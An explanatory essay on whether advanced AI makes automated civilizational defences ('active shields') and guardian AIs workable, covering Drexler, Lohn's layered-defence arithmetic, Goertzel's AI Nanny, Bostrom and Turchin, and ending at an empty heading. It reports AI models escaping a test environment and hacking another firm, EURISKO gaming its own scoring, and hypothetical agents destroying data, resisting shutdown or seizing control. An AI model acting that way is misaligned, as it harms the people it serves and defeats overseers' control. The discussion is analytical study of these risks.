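# Whether advanced AI makes active civilizational shields workable or dangerous

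## What an active shield is and why AI enters into it

An active shield is an automated defence, covering a society or the whole planet, that detects dangerous things and destroys or disables them before they spread. The danger might be a pathogen, malicious software, a weapon, or a machine that copies itself. Nobody has built an active shield on the scale of a civilization, but smaller things work on the same principle. White blood cells patrol the body for microbes, and security programs cut infected computers off from their networks. People are interested in the larger version because they worry about technologies that would let a small group, or an accident, do harm nearly everywhere at once. Artificial intelligence (AI) is relevant because such a fast and widespread defence would have to run largely without people, and its builders may need AI even to design it.

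### Drexler's definition

The term "active shield" comes from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced general readers to nanotechnology, the building of structures atom by atom. The book centres on the assembler, an imagined molecular-scale machine that could build almost anything, including more assemblers. A machine that can get itself copied is a replicator, and Drexler feared that someone would deliberately release replicators that would then multiply through the living world as germs multiply through a body. In chapter 11 he proposes machines that would fight dangerous replicators of every sort, much as white blood cells fight germs. He calls this kind of automated defence an active shield, to distinguish it from a fixed wall.

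Drexler saw a use for walls in the early work on assemblers, which he wanted researchers to do inside sealed laboratories that would destroy their own contents if anyone tampered with them. But he held that no fixed wall would withstand large-scale organized malice, because attackers have time to study it while it stays the same.

In chapter 12, Drexler applies the term to any automated or semi-automated system designed to protect without threatening, so finding and destroying threats is only part of what it means. The book's glossary likewise treats built-in limits on offensive use as the defining feature of a shield. His example is a defence against nuclear missiles. Devices in space detect that a thousand missiles have just taken off, judge this to be an attempted first strike, and try to shoot them down. If the devices fire only at massive launches, their owner cannot use them to pick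 off a rival's satellites or blockade space. Drexler suggested also making them unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's, so that they would protect both countries and take no daily orders from anyone's generals. Such a system would obstruct attackers as a sea or mountain range once did.

The limits have to come from the design, because the hardware does not supply them. *Defensive Weaponry*, an overview from the engineering body IEEE, points out that the same interceptor can be defensive in one configuration and offensive in another. Drexler's answer was inspection. He separated four things an outsider might know about a device: what it cannot do, what it can do, what it is, and how to make it. Someone who picks up a plastic box can tell that it neither flies nor fires bullets without learning that it is a cordless telephone or how to build one. Rival governments could therefore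 check that a shield was harmless to them while its builders kept most of their secrets. It is much less clear that a large AI program can be checked this way than that a box can.

Later writers have kept Drexler's idea of an automated defence more firmly than the limits he wanted on it. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that Drexler co-founded, describes an active shield in its chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats* as a network of systems, already in place, that detect attacks and react to them through trustworthy mechanisms. The same chapter describes a "great fear" that a shield would amount to a permanent military takeover. Most of the argument about AI and shields concerns this wider sense of an automated defence that detects threats and acts against them. One of the points in dispute is whether Drexler's limits could hold.

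Passive defence, or hardening, makes a target harder to harm without looking for the threat or attacking it. Walls and door locks do this, as do software updates that close security flaws. Active defence finds the threat and acts against it, as a guard does, or a program that spots an infected computer and disconnects it. The US Department of Defense has a more aggressive definition, which includes "limited offensive action and counterattacks" and is quoted by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, in its guide to computer defence. A shield that counterattacked its makers' enemies would be active in the military sense but would fail Drexler's test.

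### Five steps, from sensing to recovery

Drexler's missile defence senses, assesses and acts. It helps to split assessment into identifying the threat and choosing a response, since a defence can identify a threat correctly and still choose a bad response, and to add recovery as a final step. Suppose a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, is attacking a hospital's computers.

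Sensing comes first, and it needs instruments wherever the threat might appear, sending data that the attacker has not forged. In the hospital, this means software on every computer. Physical threats vary enormously in how hard they are to monitor. The Foresight Institute points out that watching for nuclear tests hardly intrudes on anyone, because a test is a large physical event and private citizens have no ordinary reason to do anything like it. Dangerous biotechnology would involve molecular-scale work in small laboratories on general-purpose equipment, so monitoring it might mean watching inside people's homes. The institute proposes a network of sensors that keeps its data encrypted and releases information only when an agreed tripwire goes off, much as a sniffer dog signals that a bag holds explosives without revealing anything else about it.

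The shield must then classify what it has sensed as a threat or not. This is fairly easy for a worm that analysts have already described but hard for one that nobody has seen. Any automated system is vulnerable at this step, because its software can only judge electronic evidence about the world, and an opponent may control some of the sensors that provide it. People may also disagree about how to classify a technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball stands for a technology that brings disaster. The institute's writers add that a ball may look grey to one observer and silver to another, and may darken with handling.

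Deciding means choosing a response, and it requires a mandate that states which actions the system may take and under what conditions. Suppose the worm has reached a computer that controls ventilators. Disconnecting that computer would stop the worm but might kill a patient. A better detector doesn't settle whether to disconnect it, so someone has to decide that beforehand or on the spot.

Neutralizing a threat means destroying, disabling or isolating it, so the shield needs some way to reach it. In the hospital, the shield only needs permission to shut off a network connection. Software cannot physically act on a germ or a drone by itself, and the Foresight Institute expects that robots would have to do that work. Neutralization is the step that gives a shield the ability to use force, which is why a faulty or stolen shield is dangerous.

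Recovery restores what the attack damaged and anything the defence damaged by mistake. The hospital needs clean copies of its records and staff who can reconnect the machines. The essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* sorts defensive technologies by whether they protect the status quo, identify attempts to change it, or restore it afterwards, and it warns that the status quo may be bad and deserve to change. Recovery also has a large effect on the step before it, because a defence can act on weaker evidence if its owners can undo the action. Disconnecting a computer therefore requires less evidence than having a robot shoot a person.

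### Where a person can sit

People could take part at several of these points, but the argument is mostly about their role after the system classifies a threat and before it neutralizes it. A person may have to approve each action, or the system may act by itself while a person supervises and can veto or halt what it does. The system may also run with no human involvement after people write its mandate and switch it on.

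Military language for these arrangements is unsettled. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows, so a person may still be able to veto an "autonomous" weapon's actions. US policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning someone who approves or initiates each action, as Horowitz explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), though many people believe it does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) criticizes writers for routinely conflating the categories.

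The US military may also be moving toward letting AI initiate actions. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision describes humans initiating actions in current practice, but looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", giving the speed of future warfare as a reason. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the quoted phrase concerns future systems and the official was describing the present.

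A shield can rely on people to varying degrees. The AI Alignment Network, a research organisation, has published a plan for an *AI Immune System (AIS)* in which people make all the decisions in 2026 and 2027. From 2027 to 2032 the system would handle known threats automatically and leave new kinds to people, and by 2035 it would run almost entirely on its own. These dates are aspirations, but the middle stage is sensible, and many discussions overlook the option of basing human involvement on how familiar the threat is.

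People are removed from the decision because their review takes too long. If a threat doubles every hour and a reviewer takes ten hours to approve a response, one copy becomes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 copies in that time, and the hospital that could have isolated one computer now has to isolate about a thousand. If the threat doubled only once a day, it would grow by about a third during the same review, and waiting might be quite reasonable. Drexler made a related point about rival powers. He wrote that countries had survived falling several years behind in military technology, but that with fast replicators or advanced AI, a lag of one day could be fatal.

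A defence works at machine speed when it detects and responds faster than a person could review each decision. At that speed, a human supervisor's veto loses much of its value. A supervisor who has two seconds to stop an action and cannot check the evidence in that time provides no real oversight.

### Mistakes, agents and alignment

Classifiers need review because they make two kinds of errors. A miss is a failure to recognize a real threat, as when an antivirus program lets a new worm through because it resembles nothing on the program's list. A false alarm is a harmless thing treated as a threat, as when an email filter discards a real message from a hospital. Making a classifier more sensitive reduces misses but increases false alarms. Reducing both requires a better classifier or better evidence.

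For a shield with weapons, a false alarm can be as bad as a missed threat. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded the report. The Foresight Institute credits him with preventing an all-out nuclear war, though nobody can know that, since others might have caught the error after him. Still, he had time to doubt the report, and a fast threat can double in the time a person needs to do that.

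AI could shorten the review by taking over some of the judgment. A simple filter only sorts messages into two piles, whereas an agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, from the AI Alignment Network, describes agents as AI models combined with goals, permissions and tools. An agent with the job of protecting the hospital might read the network logs, guess how the worm got in, write a repair, install it and check that it worked, without anyone having listed those steps. That freedom would let it deal with a worm nobody had seen before, but it also gives the agent many more ways to go wrong.

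This is why alignment matters. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Suppose the hospital's agent has the goal of removing every copy of the worm, and it erases the patient records because they contain copies. The agent recognized the threat correctly and reached its stated goal, but it was misaligned, so a more accurate detector would not have saved the records.

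### The dispute

The comparison with an immune system has spread from nanotechnology to AI. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *To defend against malicious AI*, Ali Nouri (2025) urged the United States to use AI to build a "digital immune system" "that can fight back" against malicious uses of the technology. In July 2026, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet and hacked another AI firm.

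Advocates of AI-run shields argue that AI can supply the speed and skill such a defence needs. Critics reply that an AI able to do this is itself a new danger, either because of its own faults or because whoever controls it could misuse it.

That disagreement has produced several positions. The most hopeful people follow Drexler, who argued that shields can succeed because living things already defend themselves against replicators, and they look to AI for the engineering. Some writers would give one guardian AI, sometimes called a "nanny AI", the authority to protect the whole world. Critics object that people would then need protection from the guardian. The Foresight Institute favours a multipolar shield, in which separately owned defenders watch one another as well as outside threats. Others would build the defence from bounded AI services, each of which does one defined task with limited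 resources and then stops. Still others would focus on hardening and avoid hunting threats as far as possible.

These camps disagree on several questions that evidence can at least inform. One is how often defence needs machine speed, and how often a person would have had time to look. Another is what happened when machines that militaries had authorised to fire had faulty sensor readings, which bears on any shield that uses force. They also disagree on whether present AI agents keep to the tasks and permissions that people give them, and whether engineers can prove mathematically that a system will never exceed its mandate. The last question is whether to rely on one guardian or many defenders if a shield is going to fail at some point. One guardian's failure would reach everywhere, while many defenders might fight each other or all share the same flaw.

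## The case that AI makes active shields workable

Drexler made his case that AI could make a shield work in 1986, when the best programs did only narrow parts of an engineer's job. He spread the argument over several chapters of *Engines of Creation*, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Defence against replicators and other attackers already works. Immune systems hold off germs, and police hold off criminals.
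2. Defenders fight on home ground. They have prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies, whatever the technology.
3. AI could do engineering about a million times faster than people, so in a single year its owners could put a million years' worth of design into a shield.
4. Engineers could pit threats and shields against each other inside sealed laboratories until they found a defence that reliably won.
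5. AI systems can check other AI systems, much as courts and governments check one another.

Drexler thought that if all this holds, the first group with advanced AI might explore the limits of physics well enough to build a reliable shield against every threat those limits allow. He argued that people can know something is possible before they know how to do it, and he didn't claim to know what the shield would look like.

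### The attacker's head start

Drexler conceded that dangerous replicators would become possible before a shield against them. The replicators will be "far simpler to design than systems that can thwart them", he wrote, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, and a shield would need parts that only assemblers could build. The novelist John Robert Marlow (2004), in *The Superswarm Option*, called Drexler's shields "seemingly suicidal" and proposed a swarm of simpler machines, spread through the air, oceans and ground before anyone released a dangerous replicator. But he admitted that his swarm, too, could not be built until the threat had arrived, and that nothing could stop the swarm if it went rogue.

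Drexler's answer was to buy time. He called whoever builds assemblers first the "leading force", and presumed it would be an organisation controlled by one or more governments. It would keep its replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. It could design them to copy themselves only a fixed number of times, or to need a synthetic "vitamin" that exists only in the laboratory. Everyone else would get limited assemblers, which make only the products programmed into them. The leading force could also divide the work of making the first assemblers so that nobody knew more than a small part, then destroy its records of how it was done.

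These measures deal with accidents better than with theft or rival research. Drexler called the secrecy and the restricted machines "no more than delaying tactics" because he expected someone else to develop assemblers eventually. The leading force therefore has to finish the shield during the delay, which is why much of the argument depends on how fast AI can design things.

Drexler (2006) later revised his view of the threat, writing in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that nobody needs to build tiny self-replicating machines because desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient. That makes an accidental plague less likely, since ordinary industry would have no reason to make replicators that live in the open, but it doesn't help against someone who makes them on purpose.

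### Immune systems and home ground

Immune systems show that molecular machines can defeat molecular machines, even after a billion years of competition. But a species can survive while immune systems fail in many of its members, and evolution improves the defence through those deaths. Drexler thought that a tough replicator could reduce the living world to dust in days. A shield against that would have to work the first time, because no other population would be left to learn from its failure. He acknowledged that failures have been common in nature, but he didn't discuss how much a shield's smaller tolerance for failure weakens the comparison with immune systems.

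The blog essay *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* argues the same point from history: if attackers generally had the advantage, nations would constantly start wars, but most times and places have been peaceful. One of its examples is nuclear weapons, which have kept an uneasy peace between great powers. That peace comes from fear of retaliation, which has no effect on an accident or a self-copying machine. The history is better evidence that governments avoid attacking one another than that a defence could stop an attack once it began.

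Home ground is an advantage when the defender is already established and the attacker is small. Drexler assumes this situation. He thought it hard to predict who would win an open-ended arms race between powers that all had replicating assemblers. His shield faces weaker opponents because the leading force has already stopped its rivals from catching up, so attackers have only what they can gather in secret inside the protected territory. The home-ground advantage therefore comes from a monopoly of power that must exist before the shield.

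### A million years of design in one year

Drexler based the million-fold speedup on electronic signals travelling about a million times faster than nerve signals, which move at under a hundred metres per second. He imagined a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing fifteen megawatts and cooled by fast-flowing water, that would do a year of a human engineer's design work every ten seconds.

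The estimate concerns how fast a machine might think, but engineers also have to find out whether their designs work. Drexler's reply was that today's engineers run many tests because ordinary materials are hard to control. Assemblers would make objects to exact specifications, so designers could calculate most results, and they could run a million small experiments at once when calculation failed. That reply assumes the technology that the shield's builders would still be learning to use. In his 2006 preface, Drexler welcomed a US National Research Council committee's review of his technical work. The committee concluded that properties such as error rates and speed of operation "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has noted the lack of consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing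 is feasible. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* records the common criticism that experimenters have made very little progress towards it since 1992, but adds that the theory behind computers and rockets also came decades before anyone built them.

Recent forecasts of AI-driven research are far more modest than Drexler's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, a speed-up of a little over ten times. A one-year lead would then equal roughly ten years of ordinary progress, which could be a decisive military advantage but is far too little to explore every physically possible threat. The paper predicts larger gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, than in fields where experiments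 are slow or expensive, such as drug development. A shield against malware would therefore benefit more than a shield against germs.

The same forecast does suggest that a leader would have some advantage. It estimates that the total research effort of AI systems could keep growing by at least 25 times a year after it matches that of human researchers. On that trend, a rival one year behind on the same path would have about a twenty-fifth of the leader's AI effort. But a year later the rival would have the effort and tools the leader has now, and could use them to look for holes in the shield.

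Drexler's best answer to this is that AI will quickly take many fields to the limits set by natural law, where progress stops. A leader who gets there first would then have nothing new to fear from followers. This works only if defence beats attack at those limits, and no amount of design time can guarantee that. If some attack has no possible counter, more engineering would only lead to its discovery.

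### Evolving shields in sealed laboratories

Drexler's sealed laboratory is the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. Anyone could plug it into a computer and build microscopic machines in it. He wanted engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems to use these laboratories, in various sizes, to test shields against threats in a long series of tiny battles. Promising shields would then go on to Earthlike test sites in space.

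His model was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that learned its own rules of thumb. It designed fleets for a naval war game by running simulated battles overnight, and Lenat sifted through the results each morning. Their fleets won the national championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the 1981 result. The example shows that a machine can find winning strategies that experienced players ridicule. However, the game had two hundred pages of fixed rules, while a real attacker can do anything that physics permits. One of EURISKO's rules of thumb also exploited the program's scoring, earning the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable idea. A shield that evolves through laboratory battles could likewise learn to win them without becoming better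 at protecting people.

The laboratories also pose a security problem, because Drexler designed them to let information out while keeping the machines in. Someone who built a successful replicator inside one would leave with a tested design. That design would be harmless only while nobody outside had a freely programmable assembler to build it with, so the laboratories, like the home-ground advantage, depend on the leading force's monopoly.

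Drexler argued by analogy that AI systems can check one another. Scientists criticise each other's ideas, branches of government restrain each other, and unreliable people form reliable institutions. He thought programs could do the same if they were numerous and diverse. People in institutions usually have separate interests and make different mistakes, but Drexler only assumed that AI systems would differ in the same way.

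### Can anyone stay far enough ahead?

Drexler wanted a lead that was "comfortable enough for us to proceed with caution", because people who think they might lose a race can panic. He thought that if the democracies pursued a breakthrough in secret, the Soviet Union would probably find out and might attack while it still could. He rejected conquest as a way to suppress rival research, since it would mean occupying countries that had nuclear weapons. He proposed keeping the lead, making the institutions that held it as open as possible, offering Soviet scientists a role, and not threatening any government's control of its own territory.

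This is hard to reconcile with Drexler's argument that shields are feasible. In that argument, the leading force probably uses its strength to ensure that "no opponents are allowed to catch up", so the shield faces only small, secret attackers. But a government that is forbidden to catch up has lost some control of its own territory, at least over its laboratories. Drexler's middle path requires rivals to trust the leader's institutions enough to accept permanent inferiority. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter of a later book, answers "a clear yes" to whether people of goodwill could use nanotechnology safely, but only "an apprehensive maybe" to whether anyone could keep the peace.

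In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper written after the Cold War, a University of Maryland researcher doubted that any country would ever gain a decisive lead. Research on the relevant technologies was already spread across the world, and once assemblers seemed about five years away, several countries would race to build them. Being early would be expensive, so a country with a much smaller budget might finish only a little later. The researcher thought even an all-out national effort would gain a few years at most. During that time, nuclear weapons would still deter the leader from disarming everyone else, and its rivals would be hurrying to catch up. The likely result was several powers with similar technology, each under pressure to strike before its opponents had finished building.

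How much this matters depends on the speed-up. If Drexler's millionfold figure were right, a lead of a few months would be enough, and the Maryland objection would mostly concern politics. If AI speeds engineering up tenfold, a lead of a few years would give the leader a few decades of engineering progress. During that lead, it would have to design a shield, test it and persuade the rest of the world to live under it. People would still decide at human speed whether to accept it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a thought experiment in which twentieth-century history runs ten times faster and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

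### Layered defence against many AI attackers

Defenders may be able to do well without a monopoly. Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined this mathematically for computer networks in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. He starts from the fact that worms already attack on an enormous scale but use the same method each time, so a target that stops one copy usually stops them all. AI might make every attempt different.

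Suppose a network has *n* defences and each one fails against a given attack with probability *p*. If the defences fail independently, an attack gets past all of them with probability *p*<sup>n</sup>. With *N* independent attacks, the probability *L* that at least one gets through is

*L* = 1 − (1 − *p*<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>

which is roughly *N* × *p*<sup>n</sup> when that product is small. Take poor defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time. Ten of them are enough to hold five attacks to about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach. For a million attacks, 25 of the same defences achieve the same result. The attacks have multiplied by 200,000 and the defences by two and a half.

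The result relies heavily on the layers failing independently. If each attack has a one-in-a-million chance of opening every layer at once, for example with a stolen administrator password, a million attacks have about a 63 per cent chance of causing a breach, and adding layers doesn't change that.

Lohn then allows attackers to learn, so a defence stays beaten for any attacker who has beaten it once. The defender has to detect the intruder before the last layer falls. Detection removes the attacker, and the defender repairs everything. Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, with a 5 per cent chance of detection on every attempt. An attacker fails about 285 times on average before getting through. The chance of staying hidden for all 285 is 0.95<sup>285</sup>, or about one in 2.2 million, and Lohn puts the chance of any breach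 among the 100,000 at just under 5 per cent.

That figure is too low because it is based on attackers with average luck, and the attackers who get in are luckier than average. In this example an attempt is as likely to break the defence as to give the attacker away. Each attacker so has a roughly even chance of passing each defence, and passes all 15 about once in 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 campaigns. About three of the 100,000 would succeed. The defender needs slightly more than 20 defences, rather than 15, to get the risk back under 5 per cent. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds. Each added defence halves the number of successful attackers, so if the number of attackers doubles, the defender needs only one more.

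Lohn leaves out attackers who share what they learn, on the grounds that they would worry about defenders listening in. Thousands of copies of one AI model working for one owner would have less reason than rival criminals to keep secrets from each other. How much sharing harms the defender depends on whether the defender repairs its defences. If attackers pool every success and the defender catches individuals without fixing what they broke, all 15 defences fall after about 300 attempts in total, by which time the defender has caught only about 15 of the 100,000 attackers. If the defender repairs every defence after each detection, as Lohn assumes, the pooled knowledge keeps going out of date and attackers gain little from it. Lohn also leaves out the benefit to the defender when a repair made after one intrusion shuts out everyone else who had found the same weakness.

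Speed matters in a similar way. If AI speeds up attack and detection by the same factor, each attack is as likely to succeed as before. Attackers can make more attempts, but a few extra layers of defense compensate for that. If detection becomes slower relative to attack, the defender is in much more trouble, because the number of attacks it can withstand depends exponentially on the ratio of the two speeds.

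### Why some people expect AI to favour defenders

Lohn gives several practical reasons for thinking defenders could keep up. AI could investigate many more alerts than human staff can, so a network's owner could make its alarms more sensitive without getting more false alarms than it can handle. Owners also control the network itself, an advantage Drexler would have recognised. They can limit how fast files leave, lock accounts after failed logins, or require a person to approve risky actions, all of which slow an attacker down. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms, and AI cannot speed up the encryption of a hard drive. Lohn calls this a starting point for debate, and he notes that each layer of defence can annoy users or slow their work.

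*Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* predicts more confidently that language models and formal verification (mathematical proof that software does what it should) will make hacking prohibitively hard. That is mainly an argument for hardening. The essay's proposals for pandemics are similar. They include sewage monitoring, air filters, ultraviolet light and rapid vaccines, none of which requires a machine that autonomously hunts down pathogens. Better software and cleaner air could both favour defenders without making an active shield any easier to build.

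Layers also cost much more outside computers. The essay estimates that current American interceptors stop a long-range missile about 50 per cent of the time and cost close to $100 million each. If the interceptors failed independently, firing ten at each warhead would let about one in a thousand through, at a cost of about a billion dollars per warhead. Lohn's arithmetic applies here too, but an attacker can add a warhead for less than a billion dollars. AI would have to make interception much cheaper, not just speed up the decision to fire.

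Even if AI comes to favour defenders, it may do so too late for some threats. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that aligned superintelligence might solve some of the problems that rapid progress creates, but that some of those problems will arrive before it does. This warning resembles Drexler's concession about replicators and immune systems.

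## The case for a single guardian AI

If dangerous technologies arrive before a shield does, somebody has to hold them back until it is ready. Drexler gave that job to the people of his leading force, while the computer scientist Ben Goertzel suggested giving it to an AI.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI more intelligent than people that would keep the planet under control for up to 200 years and then give up power. He called it a nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He agreed with critics that the idea was odious, but he thought the same of government and saw no better realistic alternative.

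### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel wanted to delay the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far more intelligent than humans changes the world faster than people can follow. He thought it could be wonderful or could kill everyone, and that people needed time to learn how to bring about a good one.

Goertzel's argument has five premises. First, nobody can stop technology from advancing. Second, as it advances, small groups can do more damage with less skill and money. Third, its advance also makes people less able to monitor what everyone else is developing. Fourth, an AI nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that reliably produced a good Singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long halt to new technology would be undesirable. Goertzel thought the first four were likely but not certain, and the fifth is a value judgement.

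The fourth premise matters most, because a nanny that is as hard to build as the real solution would not give us more time. Goertzel believed it because he thought nobody knew how to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrote itself into something vastly more intelligent, and a nanny that hardly changed itself would avoid the problem. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's reply that a safe nanny would still require solving most of the same problems, which is a difficulty for any powerful defensive AI.

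The nanny needs three capabilities. It needs enough intelligence to recognise dangerous inventions that people would overlook, and Goertzel compared it to a clever person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. It needs worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world, so that nobody can work in secret. It also needs control of robots, robot factories, self-driving cars and the control systems of buildings so that it can act on what it sees. Goertzel called its intelligence only mildly superhuman, but he also put it as far above humans as humans are above apes. Apes have no say in what humans do, so the limits on the nanny have to work without much help from the people it looks after.

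Goertzel put those limits, along with the nanny's duties, into its preprogrammed goals:

- It has a strong inhibition against changing its goals, so that it doesn't drift from protecting people to some other purpose.
- It has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence, which would turn it into the kind of runaway AI it exists to prevent.
- It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, so that its rule is not permanent.
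- It must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals. This covers rival AIs as well as weapons.
- It must help to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which makes the wait easier to bear. Someone might work out how to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, and Goertzel's answer to the remaining 180 was that people would be alive and enjoying themselves.
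- It has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. This is the main protection against tyranny.
- It must listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals, in case its makers worded them badly.

All of this assumes an AI that has an explicit list of goals and calculates which actions serve them best. Goertzel expected the first advanced AI to be of this type. He thought a nanny would be harder to make from an AI that copied the brain, because its designers would understand it less well. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks trained on data. Nobody can edit a list of their goals, so they are closer to the case that worried him.

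Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considered a nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or human-level AIs will have given up trying to create one. Goertzel replied that a nanny is a plausible way for that to happen. A permanent nanny conflicts with his own fifth premise.

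### Why one authority

Ordinary policing can miss many crimes without society collapsing, because each crime does limited harm. That changes if a single group can cause a global catastrophe. If a thousand groups try, and the police stop each attempt with 99 per cent reliability, about ten will succeed. To keep the chance of even one success below 5 per cent, the police could miss only about one attempt in 20,000.

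Gaps between countries are worse than random misses, because attackers can look for them. If one government refuses to take part, any group that wants to build the weapon can move there. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) make the same point about AI in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, arguing that making one system safe doesn't stop somebody from building an unsafe one elsewhere. This is the best argument for a single guardian rather than a collection of national defences.

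The case for a single guardian AI applies only to threats that nobody can contain after their release. Drexler's shield would attack a replicator that had already escaped, so it could work even if a few laboratories went undiscovered. The guardian would have to find every laboratory, because the argument assumes that an escaped threat cannot be contained.

Complete coverage also doesn't require a single ruler if all governments enforce the same rules and inspect one another. Turchin and colleagues considered a United Nations agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They concluded that it would need the right to use force and much tighter and faster controls than the nuclear agency has, and would then amount to a world government built to contain AI.

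### Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom gave the argument its most general form. To illustrate a black ball from his urn of inventions, he imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers nuclear fission and realises that anyone can make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In that scenario, governments might ban nuclear physics, or try to get rid of all glass, metal and sources of electricity. Factions might fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build another bomb. Real atomic bombs need materials that are very hard to make, but nobody knew this before physicists had done the research.

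The economist Robin Hanson quotes this example and the definition of the hypothesis in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be destroyed unless it leaves its present condition. In that condition, governments have limited capacity for preventive policing, the world has limited capacity to govern itself, and many actors have diverse motives, some of whom would use a terrible weapon.

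These first two weaknesses leave the world open to different threats. Preventive policing would stop an individual or small group before it acted. Global governance would deal with states that have strong reasons to break an agreement, as in an arms race. Bostrom argues, in the passage reproduced in *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, that a world with rapid innovation and many kinds of people stays vulnerable until it has closed both gaps. The Next Web (2019) lists two other responses he considered: restricting technological development and ensuring that there is no large population of people with the usual range of human motives.

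Bostrom called the argument only a pro tanto reason for surveillance and preventive policing, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him as adding that this reason gets stronger, roughly in proportion, as the hypothesis becomes more likely, and notes that he goes on to discuss the downsides of surveillance and global governance. He didn't claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Hanson was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

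Under the hypothesis, the world may need the power to watch individuals and the power to overrule states. Human institutions could hold these powers, so the hypothesis does not require an AI ruler either. A guardian AI would be the most concentrated way to supply both.

### Turchin's weaker guardians

Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, accepted that only a powerful AI could stop other people from building dangerous AI. But he thought Goertzel's nanny was itself a superintelligence, with all the problems of controlling one. He and his colleagues described the aim as a "Goldilocks' path", with a guardian strong enough to control research but weak enough for people to control.

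Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, proposed an AI police force without general intelligence. Its power would come from access to enormous amounts of data. Monitoring software would run in every research centre capable of building advanced AI, and the system would look for early signs of forbidden work elsewhere. As an example of such prediction, Turchin cited Palantir software that picked out potential criminals in New Orleans by analysing their social networks. The system would also watch for biological and nuclear dangers.

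Turchin thought an AI police system would most probably come from an intelligence agency of the United States or China. The agency would use narrow AI to gain a decisive military advantage, take over the world, install the police system and then either ban advanced AI or develop it slowly. He did not recommend this plan, which he said "could be both dangerous and immoral". He would have preferred countries to form a United Nations committee peacefully, though he thought the committee would also need AI police.

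This version searches for known warning signs, so it may miss a new kind of danger. If the world government adds more advanced AI to catch such dangers, the control problem returns. This version also leaves people in charge, and Turchin worried that officials might run the government for private profit and that the surveillance system might have "a blind spot in its center". He wondered whether everyone watching everyone else might work better than central control, though that arrangement would no longer be a single guardian.

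In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin considered a different way to make the guardian safer. It would be an upload, a computer copy of a human mind made by scanning a brain. A volunteer would train for years in science and moral philosophy, then die so that others could scan the brain. The upload would start with human values and would struggle to improve itself, because a mind with ordinary human memory cannot grasp its own code, which he put at about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. He also thought that people could follow its thoughts, and that running it a thousand times faster would improve its performance only modestly.

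The last claim is doubtful. A mind at that speed would do almost three years of thinking in a day, and Turchin and colleagues themselves suggest that a fast human copy might gain global power by manipulating people and designing weapons.

An upload would also have human failings. It might abuse its power, go mad or refuse to let anyone switch it off, and Turchin acknowledged that it might feel like a slave. He proposed surrounding it with narrow AI programs that record its thoughts, regulate its emotions, reward useful behaviour and look for mental illness. Whoever controlled those programs would then have a great deal of control over the guardian.

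The main drawback of using an upload as the guardian is its slow development. Researchers have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, but Turchin noted that after 30 years they still couldn't model it properly. Training software to behave like a particular person would be quicker, but he admitted that a simple and effective model of this sort would be the general AI he wanted to avoid. He suggested using AI police to slow other projects while the upload caught up, so the upload might need another guardian to protect it during development.

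### How a guardian differs from a shield

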